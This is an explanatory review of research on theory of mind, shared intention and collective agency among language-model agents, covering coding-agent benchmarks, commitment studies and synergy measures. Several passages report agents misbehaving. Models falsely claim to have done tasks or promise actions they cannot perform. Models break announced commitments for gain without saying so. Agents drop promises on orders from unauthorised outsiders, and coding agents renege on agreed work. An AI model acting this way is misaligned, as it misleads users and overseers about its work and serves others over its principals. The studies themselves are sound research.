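Li, Naito and Shirado conclude that the agents do not consider what others might know but have not said. This would be a failure of theory of mind, similar to the tailor's assumption that the surgeon has the same information. The agents had not been told that their facts differed, but telling GPT-4.1 this raised its score on three tasks from 23% to only 37%. Asking agents to share everything raised it to 47%.

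It worked better to simply require each agent to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong. On the 18 tasks, this brought GPT-4.1 to 80.0%, without anyone mentioning that the agents knew different things. The agents may fail more because they do not habitually volunteer information than because they cannot think about what others know.

People are far from perfect at this too. On the three tasks that human groups also tried, people improved from 13% before discussion to 39% after it, compared with 60% for people who had all the facts from the start. GPT-4.1 improved from 1% to 23%, compared with 73% when it had all the facts and worked alone. Discussion helped both about equally, but GPT-4.1 remained much further below its result with all the facts.

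### Two coding agents, one project

Researchers have tested this with programming, which companies already assign to agents. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents different features of the same program to build. The agents worked on separate copies and could send each other messages. In January 2026, pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half as often as a single agent that built both features.

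Messages made the agents' edits less likely to conflict but did not reliably raise the success rate. The researchers read 50 failed runs to find out why. In 42%, one agent had clearly said what it was doing, and the other acted as if it were not happening. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and in 26% communication failed, such as when a question went unanswered.

Khatua and colleagues interpret the largest group as a failure to model the partner's state. An agent could instead have forgotten the message during a long job. They also suggest that training may teach models to distrust claims they cannot check, such as a partner's account of what it has done in a separate copy.

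Newer models have not solved the problem. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and three open-weight models in November 2026. In some tasks, the two requests require changes to the same piece of code. For example, one developer might want a list sorted without regard to capital letters, while another wants the option to reverse the order. A single design can satisfy both, but two separate edits to the same line cannot simply be combined. In other tasks, the agents have to agree on how their parts connect. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests.

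| Set-up | Competing edits | Connected parts |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62 | 86 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54 | 77 |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16 | 57 |
| Two at once, aware of each other | 26 | 60 |
| Two at once, with messages | 20 | 63 |
| Two at once, with messages and each other's request | 56 | 83 |

Nearly all of the single agent's failures came from faulty code. When two agents worked on competing edits at the same time, 58% of the failures came from combining two halves that had each passed their own tests. So coding skill does not explain most of the drop.

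When edits competed, 88% of the agents' conversations concerned the code in dispute, and 59% reached a concrete agreement. But agents left about a third of the messages unread, and they read fewer than a quarter before starting to edit. The problem here was poor timing more than a poor model of the partner. Timing can't fully explain such failures, because they also occurred in CooperBench, where every message appeared automatically in the recipient's next prompt.

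Giving each agent the other's request recovered most of the loss. The agents could have asked for this information, so they may have failed to see that they needed it. But the prompt also told them to solve both problems together, and in 15% of these conversations one agent did all the work.

One result from the agents that took turns looks more like a failure to model another mind. The second agent overwrote its predecessor's edits in 30% of hand-offs when it could see the history of those edits, and in 15% when it saw only the current code. The records suggest that agents often compared the edits with their own instructions and took them for failed attempts at the same job, without considering that someone else might have wanted something different.

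### Adding a record of beliefs

Agents that lose track of what their partners know might do better if they write it down. Li, Chong and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models*, tried this in an early study of agent teams playing a cooperative text game. The teams showed signs of collaboration and of reasoning about nested beliefs, but they planned poorly because the agents lost track of long histories and made up false details about the state of the game. Keeping an explicit record of their beliefs improved both their play and their answers about what teammates believed. A written record helps with memory and planning, which were the main obstacles here, whether or not it improves theory of mind.

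Later results are less encouraging. In *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Kostka and Chudziak (2026) had three agents deliver food, medicine and security to the districts of a city. In some runs, each agent first wrote down what it expected the others to do. In others, it wrote down its own beliefs, and a logic program checked them for contradictions. GPT-4o did well with or without these additions. Weaker models often predicted their teammates wrongly and coordinated worse as a result, although Llama 3.1 8B did best when it wrote down only what it expected the others to do. All the models were at least a year old when the paper came out.

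Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, separated three kinds of help that such studies often combine. A robot and a simulated human did household tasks together, such as moving plates to the kitchen, each controlled by its own copy of a model. They could not talk. The researchers tested four models on 1,000 tasks with every combination of these additions:

- Seeing what the partner was doing while both were in the same room reduced wasted effort for every model.
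- Automatically exchanging what they knew about the location of objects cut the time needed by up to 25%, but hardly changed how often they succeeded.
- Predicting the partner's next action before choosing one's own lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons.

The last result contrasts with the earlier games, in which predicting first helped GPT-4 to take turns and helped several models against the employer. A wrong prediction may be worse than none, and even with complete knowledge of the house, the two Llama models were wrong more than half the time about what kind of action their partner would take next. The description of the partner's possible actions that the prediction prompt added may also have distracted the models. Szlatincsán and colleagues conclude that the agents coordinated by reacting to what they could see of each other, with little anticipation.

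Putting a prediction in words may add to the problem by committing the agent to a single guess. *ToM2Vec* (2026) instead trains an agent to produce a list of numbers that resembles its partner's internal activity and can represent several possible plans at once. Both partners use the same model during training because the numbers have to mean the same thing to each. An agent working with another company's model would not have that advantage.

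## Can language agents share an intention?

Two agents can tell each other everything they know and still each do only their own job. Friends who paint a house together also share the intention that *they* paint it. Cognitive scientists have turned one account of shared intention into a working program, which makes it clearer what to look for in language agents.

### One imagined mind

Stacy, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation*, start from an ideal team with a single mind that moves the members as if they were its limbs. No such mind exists, so each member imagines it, works out what it intends, and then does their own part. Stacy and colleagues call this the Imagined We. They describe the joint mind by its beliefs b, desires d and intentions i:

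P(mind) = P(b) × P(d) × P(i | b, d)

The last term makes what "we" intend depend on what we believe and want. Members infer the intention by working out which one would have made everyone's actions likely.

Suppose Ana and Ben are hunting two equally good deer, one to the north and one to the east, and need each other to catch either. Both can see the deer and want one, so only the intention is in doubt. After each round of moves, each hunter updates the probability of a joint target g:

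P(g | Ana's move, Ben's move) ∝ P(Ana's move | g) × P(Ben's move | g) × P(g)

Suppose a hunter steps north with probability 0.8 and east with probability 0.2 if their team is chasing the north deer, and the reverse if it is chasing the east deer.

| Round | Ana | Ben | Probability that "we" are after the north deer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.5 |
| 1 | North | East | 0.5 |
| 2 | North | North | 0.94 |
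| 3 | North | North | 0.996 |

In round 1 the hunters' moves cancel out, so each deer still has a 0.5 probability of being the target. In round 2 both hunters happen to step north, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32 for the north deer and 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02 for the east deer. The probability that the north deer is the target is now 0.32 / 0.34, or about 0.94. From then on both hunters mostly go north, which strengthens the evidence further. *Bootstrapping an Imagined We for Cooperation* describes this as converging on a joint intention from randomness.

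Ana treats both hunters' moves, including her own, as evidence about one shared target, so she doesn't have to work out what Ben thinks she is going to do. If each hunter followed the other instead, they would swap directions after round 1 and might keep swapping. The two hunters' versions of "we" can still differ. If a bush hides Ana's second step from Ben, his probability is 0.8 while hers is 0.94, but later moves can make the two converge again.

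The same reasoning helps with vague messages. If I say "red" and there is a red object near each of us, you can assume I mean the one near you, because I would have fetched the one near me myself. Stacy and colleagues simulated a game in which one player knows the target and can name only its shape or its colour. With nine objects, Imagined We players earned 71.5% of the best possible score. Players who considered only who should fetch what earned 19.4%, and players who only interpreted the message earned 3.7%.

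People seem to commit to a target in a similar way. *Joint Commitment in Human Cooperative Hunting through an “Imagined We”* compared human teams in a hunting game with Imagined We teams and with programs trained by reinforcement learning to share the reward. The human and Imagined We teams settled on one prey and caught it, even with several to choose from. The reward-sharing programs did not keep this up, and in one recording three of them each chase a different prey. Replacing people with Imagined We hunters changed a team's performance little, while adding reward-sharing hunters made it worse. Sharing a reward is evidently not enough for hunters to agree on how to get it.

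But researchers designed the Imagined We to reason about a joint mind. Its success shows that such reasoning works in these games, but it isn't evidence about whether language models reason this way.

### Tests borrowed from infancy

*The SocialAI School* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2023) turns Tomasello's work into tests designed partly with language agents in mind. The tests take place in small grid worlds where an agent meets a scripted partner. Some worlds test joint attention or whether the agent understands pointing. Others test imitation, including role reversal, in which the agent learns one part of a joint task and then has to play its partner's part. A child who thinks of the task as "ours", with two roles in it, should know something about the other role without having practised it.

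Most of the experiments used agents trained by reinforcement learning. They tested whether an agent that had learned to follow pointing could do so in a new setting, and whether learning one role helped with the other. Kovač and colleagues also ran language models in text versions of the worlds, as a case study to show the range of agents their tool could handle. Those models date from 2023, so their results are weak evidence about current ones. The agents' partners were scripts with no intentions to share, so the tests can show that an agent has skills needed for joint action, but not that it has acted jointly.

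### Two coding agents, condition by condition

Suppose one language agent writes code that sorts a list of customers, and another writes code that displays the list. They agree by message on the list's format. Do they share an intention to build the program? Here, "intend" means only that an agent pursues a result over many steps and changes its plan when something gets in the way.

Bratman first requires each agent to intend that they build the program together. Telling an agent to write the sorting code does not give it this intention. If the sorting agent did something about a fault in the display, that would be better evidence of the intention. The shared-codebase tests described earlier suggest that agents can adopt this wider goal when the prompt sets it, but do not reliably do so on their own.

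Bratman also requires that the agents succeed because of both their intentions, through plans that fit together. If one agent quietly does all the work, as sometimes happened in those tests, the program may run correctly even though the agents haven't met this condition.

A protocol can make plans fit. Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GenCoord*, had two agents make things in the game Minecraft. In one task, A knows what to make and B knows which of them has to make it. A's message lists its own steps and the steps it wants B to take. A program checks that the two sets of steps fit before anyone acts, then records what each agent owes in the form C(debtor, creditor, condition, result):

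- C(A, B, none, B has the planks)
- C(B, A, B has the planks, the table is finished)

A has to deliver the planks in any case, and B has to provide the table once it has them. Models with only 0.8 billion parameters did as well with this protocol as with ordinary messages, and the median time to reach a commitment fell by 68.2%. Committing to several steps at once raised success on unfamiliar types of task from 91.3% to 98.1%. However, the program does the checking, so neither agent has to understand how the plans fit together.

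Bratman's remaining condition is common knowledge. A log that both agents see before every step, and that each knows the other sees, would come close to meeting it. Messages alone do not, because agents may leave them unread.

None of this covers Gilbert's joint commitment, under which the display agent should be entitled to complain if the sorting agent changes the format without warning. A language model can easily write a complaint or an apology because its training text contains many, so the words are weak evidence of a commitment. Several studies from 2026 examined how agents treat their promises after making them, which is better evidence.

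### Promises an agent cannot keep

A chatbot that says "I'll remind you tomorrow" may have no way to do it, because it runs only when the user writes. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens, using 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and other later actions. Four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, given no tools and no information about when they would run, promised something they couldn't do in 37.2% of replies and claimed to have done something they hadn't in another 8.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4%, although it judged its own replies.

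The automatic checker was somewhat too strict. Even if all its likely false alarms were counted as acceptable, at least 31.5% of the smaller models' replies would still be failures. The researchers also wrote about half of the requests themselves, and models failed on these more often than on requests taken from real voice commands.

Telling the smaller models when they could run reduced failures from 45.9% to 25.0%, so part of the problem was that they lacked this information. It made no difference when a scheduling tool was available. Models made 7.6% of the promises that needed this tool without trying to use it. An explicit rule to use the tool or decline reduced failures slightly, but also made models refuse more reminders they could have set. Having the model rewrite any reply the checker flagged worked better, though this only made the replies honest and did not get the reminders set.

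### Who may cancel a promise?

An agent that can keep a promise also has to know who it owes the promise to. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant in a workplace chat that promises Alice it will book a room once the agenda is final. Later, someone tells it not to book the room. If that person is Alice, or someone she has asked to decide, the assistant should drop the promise. If it is another colleague, the assistant should still book the room or check with Alice.

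Wei and colleagues varied who spoke and how they spoke in 1,440 scripted conversations. The table gives percentages for the 1,080 test conversations when the assistant had no instructions about who may cancel. "Outsider" means a colleague or bot without the right to decide.

| Model | Did not act though nobody cancelled | Acted after a valid cancellation | Dropped the promise after an outsider's message, without asking | Revived it when a colleague said to go ahead after all |
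|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 | 67 | 18 | 94 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8 | 53 | 19 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 32 | 61 | 67 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31 | 4 | 64 | 72 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36 | 21 | 58 | 72 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17 | 0 | 28 | 8 |

Qwen3.5-9B typically acknowledged Alice's cancellation but lost track of the promise and booked the room anyway a few turns later. Llama often failed to act regardless of who spoke, so its high score for obeying outsiders mostly reflects forgetting. GPT-6.1 Sol never booked a room after a valid cancellation, but it dropped the promise 83% of the time when a colleague directly told it to cancel. It did so much less often when the colleague only hinted.

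A paragraph stating the rule for who may cancel raised GPT-6.1 Sol's overall accuracy from 50% to 81%. The model could apply the rule but did not do so by default, which looks like the unused competence found in the story tests. The rule hardly helped Qwen3.5-9B to stop booking cancelled rooms. Keeping a written record of its promises did help, but without the rule Qwen also recorded cancellations by people who had no right to cancel. GPT-6 Luna needed both, and improved from 49% with the rule alone to 83% when it also kept the record.

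These results are mixed for Gilbert's account. Most of the models did not treat the promise as owed to Alice until someone told them to. GPT-6.1 Sol came closest, but following a stated policy about cancellations is different from recognising that Alice has a claim on the model.

### Breaking promises and enforcing them

An agent may also break a promise because it benefits from doing so. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, what every player in a game had announced, and let them choose in private. On average the models departed from their own announcement in 56.6% of cases, mostly without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise.

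The headline figure is hard to interpret because half of the games had two options and the others had six, so a model choosing at random would depart from its announcement 50% of the time in the former and 83% in the latter. A more telling result is that in the two-option games, models took more than 70% of the opportunities to gain by departing from the announcement. However, the researchers assigned the announcements, so that every model would face the same situations, and the models had not made these promises themselves. The researchers argue that models would probably break their own promises too, but people can feel less bound by a promise that somebody else made for them, and the same could hold for models.

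The supposed gains also depend on everyone else keeping their word. In one game, everybody suffers badly unless at least one player volunteers. If three players have announced that they will, any one of them can safely back out, but if all three reason this way, nobody volunteers.

A binding contract removes this problem. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents cross a four-by-four board, using up a chip of the matching colour for each square. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, and each leftover chip earns 5. One agent, Red, starts with 14 red chips and the other, Blue, with 14 blue chips. Each also has two green chips. On some boards, Red can reach the goal with its own chips, while Blue needs red chips.

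Suppose Blue needs Red's help to cross a red square. If Red crosses the board in the minimum six moves, it keeps ten chips and scores 70. Helping Blue would lower Red's score by 5 points, and Blue might not keep a promise to repay Red later. Under one type of contract, Blue can commit to giving Red 10 points when it reaches the goal, and the game transfers them automatically. Red then ends with 75 points and Blue with 65, instead of 70 and 0.

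The six models tested, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, did poorly on unequal boards when they could only trade. Wyse and colleagues found that contracts the agents negotiated themselves could improve on ordinary trading. *CoopEval* (2026) extends the idea to groups. Each agent proposes a contract that redistributes the rewards, and the agents vote on which to adopt.

Contracts let agents coordinate when they have no reason to trust each other, which may be more useful in practice than a shared intention. But Red in this example still does only what benefits Red. It remains in what the philosopher Raimo Tuomela calls the I-mode, which *Contractualist Moral Cognition* describes as thinking and acting as a private person.

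### Neither tools nor full partners

Whether language agents can be partners in joint action depends heavily on how much a partner must be able to do. The two coding agents could qualify today under Butterfill's account, which requires only a common outcome and matching expectations.

If partners must owe each other something, as Gilbert thinks, the case that language agents can share an intention is much weaker. Wyse and colleagues point out that people can start and stop AI agents at will, so an agent may have no lasting reputation to protect and may lose nothing by breaking a promise. One could reply that an agent can owe something even if it isn't punished for failing to deliver it. But that requires explaining what it means for a language model to owe anything, and the model's behaviour alone is unlikely to settle that.

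The philosopher Anna Strasser argues that some artificial systems are neither mere tools nor full partners. She allows for asymmetric joint actions, in which the artificial participant meets weaker conditions than the human. We already think about infants in a similar way, since they can take part in a game with an adult before they understand much about commitments. Her view fits a person working with a coding agent quite well, because the person can supply the overall goal and hold the agent to what it said it would do. The implications for two language agents working alone are less clear, because neither is a full partner.

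### "What should we do?"

Team reasoning is easier to test than shared intention because it predicts choices. The closest test so far is *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), in which copies of one model play a game once without communicating, each told that the others are copies. The benchmark compares their score with the score at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by switching alone. In most types of two-player game, the commercially hosted models and several open-weight ones beat this baseline and came close to the best joint result. The open-weight models did worse than the baseline when the players had to choose different actions. In team games with three actions, most models scored below the baseline.

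Shared habits may explain this pattern more simply than team reasoning does. Copies of a model have the same habits, so they tend to make the same choice whether or not they reason as a team, which helps when they need to match but hurts when they need to differ. Pairing different models, and changing the names and order of the options for each player, would show how much of the success depends on shared habits.

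Another approach is to change how the prompt describes the group. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes one game in two ways. Four players each receive 20 tokens and can put any number in a pot, and every token in the pot returns 0.4 to each player. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 32 tokens instead of 20. But a player loses 0.6 for each token contributed, so an individual does best by keeping them all. One prompt calls the players teammates and explains that everyone does better when the team contributes more. The other calls them rivals, each trying to earn the most for themselves.

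A model that contributes more when prompted as a teammate might be reasoning as part of a team, or it might simply be following the goal in its prompt, because the team and non-team prompts set different goals. A fairer test would change only whether the players form a team, keeping the goal and rules the same. It would also need to rule out generosity. Hi-Lo can help because a generous player still has to guess what the partner will choose, while a team reasoner doesn't. Researchers could tell the model that the partner may be inclined towards Low, and see whether it chooses High only when it expects the partner to choose High too.

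### What a test of collective mind would need

No published experiment seems to have tested whether language agents attribute a single mental state to a group that includes themselves, as Shteynberg and colleagues think people do. *Artificial Theory of Mind and Self-Guided Social Organisation* (2024) noted that no language model in a network of agents had yet stated a collective goal and rearranged the others' connections to achieve it, using a shared understanding of what each agent does.

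A test could give several agents the same fact in a channel they all read, in separate private messages, or in private messages that also spell out a few levels of who knows what. If agents think "we know this", the shared channel should help them coordinate more than the plain private messages do, and perhaps more than the messages that spell out the levels. They should also be as confident about deeply nested knowledge as about shallowly nested knowledge, like the people who read about the car crash.

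The test would also need cases in which one agent missed the message. An agent that always assumes others know what it knows, like the tailor playing with the surgeon, would appear to do well in the shared channel. An agent that understands "we" should stop using the word once it learns that a member missed the message.

To test whether language agents share an intention, researchers could fit two models to their moves in a hunting game: the Imagined We, and a model in which each agent tracks the others separately. They could then check which model better predicts what the agents do when two members of the team start towards different prey. This might be more informative than counting how often agents write "we", since they have learned from people who write it constantly. Simultaneous experience, which matters a great deal in the human studies, is hard to reproduce because a language agent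 reads a message only when the software next runs it, so two agents may experience "the same time" only as matching timestamps.

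## When is a group of agents more than its members?

Whether a group behaves as a unit is a separate question from whether its members represent it as one. A school of fish can turn away from a predator as if it were one animal, although it has no leader and presumably no fish thinks of the school as "we". Two friends carrying a sofa may think of themselves as a team and still coordinate badly. The theory of collective mind concerns what the members represent, but researchers who describe groups of language agents as collectives have mostly measured behaviour.

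### A convention without a "we"

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether many agents could settle on a shared name for something. In each game, a program picks two of 24 agents at random, and each of them chooses one of ten letters. If the letters match, both gain 100 points, and otherwise both lose 50. Each agent sees a record of its own last five games. The prompt mentions one co-player but not a population.

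Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of three Llama models all settled on a single letter, and even 200 agents could do so. An agent almost always repeats a letter that has just matched and switches after a failure. Once a letter gets ahead by chance, agents encounter it and succeed with it more often, so they use it more, even without information that a group exists.

The populations also favoured some letters over others. When Llama-3.1-70B agents could choose only Q or M, those with no record chose each about half the time, yet populations favoured M. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias that tests of isolated agents would miss, but their figures show that single agents had the bias too, in how they reacted to a mixed record. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, an unbiased agent would choose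 Q 84.8% of the time, but these agents did so only 45.1% of the time.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models might recognise the game from their training data and know that it usually ends in agreement. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that knowing the game would not tell an agent which letter to choose. A few agents that always use another letter can also overturn an established convention, which would be surprising if the other agents were only repeating what they remembered from training.

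They also asked several models whether the instructions described a game against one player or a whole population, and the models always answered one player. This is fairly direct evidence that agents can form a convention without representing the group that shares it. However, the question was about the instructions, and the models might have answered differently partway through a game. Some people in a similar experiment guessed that their partner had changed, and an agent might notice this from its record.

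### Information that only the whole carries

A convention makes the agents more alike. Other researchers look for groups whose members contribute different things. They measure this with synergy, which is information about an outcome that several parts provide together but no single part provides alone.

The standard example is the exclusive-or. Toss two fair coins and write down 1 if they differ and 0 if they match:

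| First coin | Second coin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 0 |
| Heads | Tails | 1 |
| Tails | Heads | 1 |
| Tails | Tails | 0 |

If you see only one of the coins, the result is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, but if you see both, you know the result. Mutual information, written I, measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces your uncertainty about another. Each coin alone gives 0 bits about the result and the two together give 1 bit, so all of the information is synergy.

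Information decomposition divides what two sources X₁ and X₂ tell us about an outcome Y into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergy

Redundancy is the information you could get from either source alone. If the second coin always landed the same way as the first and the result recorded how they landed, all of the information would be redundant.

Researchers can calculate only three quantities from the data, namely what each source gives alone and what both give together. Dividing these into four parts requires an extra assumption, and the choice affects the answer. Suppose the result is 1 only if both coins land heads. Together the coins then give 0.81 bits about the result, and each alone gives 0.31. A common rule sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts, here 0.31 bits, which leaves 0.5 bits of synergy. *Claims of emergence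 in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) works through the same case with another method. That method counts as synergy only what someone could reveal about the result without revealing anything about either coin alone, which is 0.31 bits.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for synergy in groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. In each round, every agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot see each other's numbers and do not know how many others there are. They learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

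This game is hard if everyone thinks alike. The prompts recommended binary search, which means always guessing the middle of the remaining range. Suppose the target sum is 137. If all ten agents follow the advice, they each say 25, then 12, 18, 15, 13 and 14. Ten 13s make 130 and ten 14s make 140, so identical guesses can't add up to 137. To succeed, some agents have to guess differently from the others, for example with seven saying 14 and three saying 13. Groups of people can reliably solve this game by taking on different roles.

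Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions:

- **Plain:** the agents received the rules and the advice about binary search.
- **Persona:** each agent also received a character, such as Andrej, a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music.
- **Persona and others:** each agent was also to think about what others might guess and what roles they might be playing, and to adjust its own guess to complement the group.

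One of his measures comes from Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*. It asks whether the group's error in one round predicts its error in the next better than the agents' separate guesses do:

score = I(V; V′) − [I(X₁; V′) + I(X₂; V′) + … + I(X₁₀; V′)]

V is how far the group's sum was from the target, V′ is the same figure one round later, and each X is how far one agent's guess was from a tenth of the target. A positive score suggests synergy, but a negative one is inconclusive because when several agents share information, the formula subtracts it once for each agent.

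Riedl also measured whether two agents' guesses jointly predict what both will do next, and how well three agents' guesses predict the group's next error. He used a separate statistical test to check whether agents differ consistently, for instance because some keep guessing higher than others. He compared the synergy and prediction measures with the same measures on shuffled records to see what chance would produce.

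### What the instruction changed

The median score was above zero in all three conditions, although the evidence was weakest in the condition that mentioned other agents (p = 0.02). The table gives the other results.

| | Plain | Persona | Persona and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Do three agents' guesses predict the next error? | No | No | Yes |
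| Do three agents add anything to the best pair? | Slightly | No | No |
| Consistent differences between agents | Fewest | More | Most |

Riedl concludes that instructing agents to think about others turned them from individuals into a stable collective with complementary roles. The third column supports part of this conclusion, since agents differed from each other more consistently and the group's next error became more predictable. Riedl assigned the prompts at random, so the instruction must have caused these changes.

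But the instruction did not clearly increase synergy, and it seems to have reduced synergy by the measure for pairs. That result also depends on the analysis. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two, the third condition showed no synergy between pairs after one correction for trends over time (p = 0.991), but it was the only condition that showed such synergy after a stricter correction (p = 0.025).

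The evidence for the main score is also weaker than its pooled p-value suggests. Only about 3.5% of single GPT-4.1 groups had a p-value below 0.05, when chance alone should produce about 5% if no group had synergy. Yet the test that pooled all the groups gave p < 10⁻¹⁶, because a pooled test can detect a slight tendency across many groups even when none is convincing by itself. In groups of a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, 3.3% fell below 0.05, and the pooled test was not significant (p = 1). The GPT-4.1 result therefore describes a tendency across hundreds of groups, and we cannot use it to identify particular groups that worked as a unit.

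The agents' new roles did not reliably help them win, either. The three conditions did not differ significantly in how often GPT-4.1 groups found the target. Riedl then tested whether the instruction helped indirectly, by increasing synergy in the first ten rounds. The estimated effect was small (0.034), and its confidence interval reached zero (p = 0.053). Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups high in both did better (p = 0.014). This fits the idea that a team needs a common aim as well as different contributions. That idea is hard to test here because groups that win quickly leave little data and groups that struggle have more time to develop roles.

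Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. The table shows the percentage of groups that found the target.

| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53 | 59 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60 | 75 | 71 |
| Qwen3-235B | 51 | 71 | 58 |

Personas seem to have helped Gemini and Qwen3 considerably. With the added instruction to think about others, Llama-3.1-70B did two points better than with personas alone, which could easily be chance, and the other three models did worse.

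### Were the agents modelling each other?

The agents could have developed roles without modelling one another. Each agent saw only its own past guesses and the group's results, so it had no direct evidence of what any other agent was doing. An agent that habitually rounds down will keep guessing a little lower than one that rounds up, and this difference may be enough to get a group past the point where everyone guesses 13 or everyone guesses 14. Personas could produce such habits because each agent keeps its own persona from round to round. The particular personas in a group did not seem to matter.

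Riedl also considered whether some agents merely adjust their guesses faster than others, but found that this could not explain all of the differences. This makes lasting habits a more likely explanation, but an agent can have a lasting habit without having a model of other agents.

The paper gives two explanations that are hard to reconcile. In one passage, Riedl attributes the sharper roles to agents predicting each other. In another, he argues that agents who cannot observe individual partners respond to the group's combined result. The second explanation fits better with the finding that three agents add nothing to the best pair. It also needs less theory of mind, since an agent can respond to a combined result without modelling the partners who produced it.

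The instruction also called for much of the behavior Riedl found. It told each agent to complement the others, who might be guessing higher or lower. An agent could comply by shifting its guesses slightly up or down. A useful control would tell agents to shift their guesses this way without mentioning anyone else. Another would replace the other nine agents with a fixed number and test whether the remaining agent behaves differently.

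The agents' written reasoning provides some evidence that they considered each other. One expected its partners, if they were clever, to "flank me with 8 and 10". Another rounded down because others might round up. The agents had little to base these guesses on, and Riedl did not test whether they were accurate.

The Qwen3 agents show that thinking about others can also hinder a agent's reasoning. Some reasoned that 8 had been too low and 9 too high, and concluded that the task was impossible, overlooking that the rest of the group could have changed their numbers. Other agents considered this but kept repeating the same reasoning because they could not find out. One agent stopped by deciding to treat everyone else as constant. To prevent such loops, Riedl had to add a line to the prompt telling agents to repeat their last guess if they found themselves reconsidering more than once.

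Riedl cautions that synergy does not imply sophisticated cognition or consciousness, and notes that such patterns also arise in much simpler systems. According to the survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, flocks of simulated birds and collisions in Conway's Game of Life also meet the 2020 paper's criteria. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, without modelling their neighbours' minds.

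### The case for measuring synergy anyway

Riedl and Rosas defended these measures in October 2026. They argue that researchers use "synergy" and "emergence" for too many different things, such as a team beating its best member or a network developing features that no single part explains, so their claims are hard to compare or dispute. They would call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task, so a test can contradict a claim of emergence.

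Riedl and Rosas argue that simpler measures are not enough, because a measure of how strongly agents depend on each other cannot distinguish ten agents who all do the same thing from ten who complement each other. This is a good reason to keep the distinction but a weaker reason to trust any particular number, because researchers have to choose what counts as a part, which outcome to predict and how far ahead to look. Riedl and Rosas accept this and ask researchers to report whether other choices give the same result. A complete decomposition is also impractical for six or more sources, so studies of larger groups have to rely on pairs, triplets or summary scores.

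Their guidelines also affect what researchers can conclude about minds from Riedl's experiment. Researchers should rule out shared cues, such as feedback that every agent receives, before they attribute synergy to interaction. They should also treat the decomposition as a description of behaviour, because a pattern that involves many agents need not come from a mechanism that involves many agents. Still, Riedl and Rosas describe the instruction to think about others as a control that moves a group from chaos to stability, and suggest that theory of mind may play a similar role inside models and in teams of people and AI. The experiment supports the claim about stability but does not show that theory of mind was responsible.

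### When one agent is a good description of many

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) offers a different test. A group counts as a collective agent if a simpler model, in which a single agent pursues a goal, correctly predicts what the group does. The model must also predict correctly when circumstances change, for example when someone alters the rewards. Almost anything can be described after the fact as pursuing some goal, so the description is informative only if it predicts how the group would respond to something new.

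Their smallest example has the same structure as the Hi-Lo game described earlier. If each agent makes the best reply to the other's choice, the two may end up at High–High or get stuck at Low–Low. A single agent choosing for both would always pick High–High. The one-agent model therefore misses the Low–Low outcome, and the pair is not a collective agent even though both agents want exactly the same thing.

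Now suppose each agent assumes that the other will adapt to whatever it chooses. Both then choose High, as the one-agent model predicts. This assumption involves some theory of mind, since each agent has to consider what the other wants and how it will respond, but neither has to think of the pair as "we". If they choose at the same moment, the assumption is false, because neither can adapt to the other, yet it still makes them behave as one agent.

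Members of a collective agent need not share its goal. In a common reinforcement learning design, one component, the critic, aims to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and another, the actor, aims to pick the action the critic rates highest. Neither aims directly at the reward, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that in a simple one-step version, the two together behave exactly like a single agent that does.

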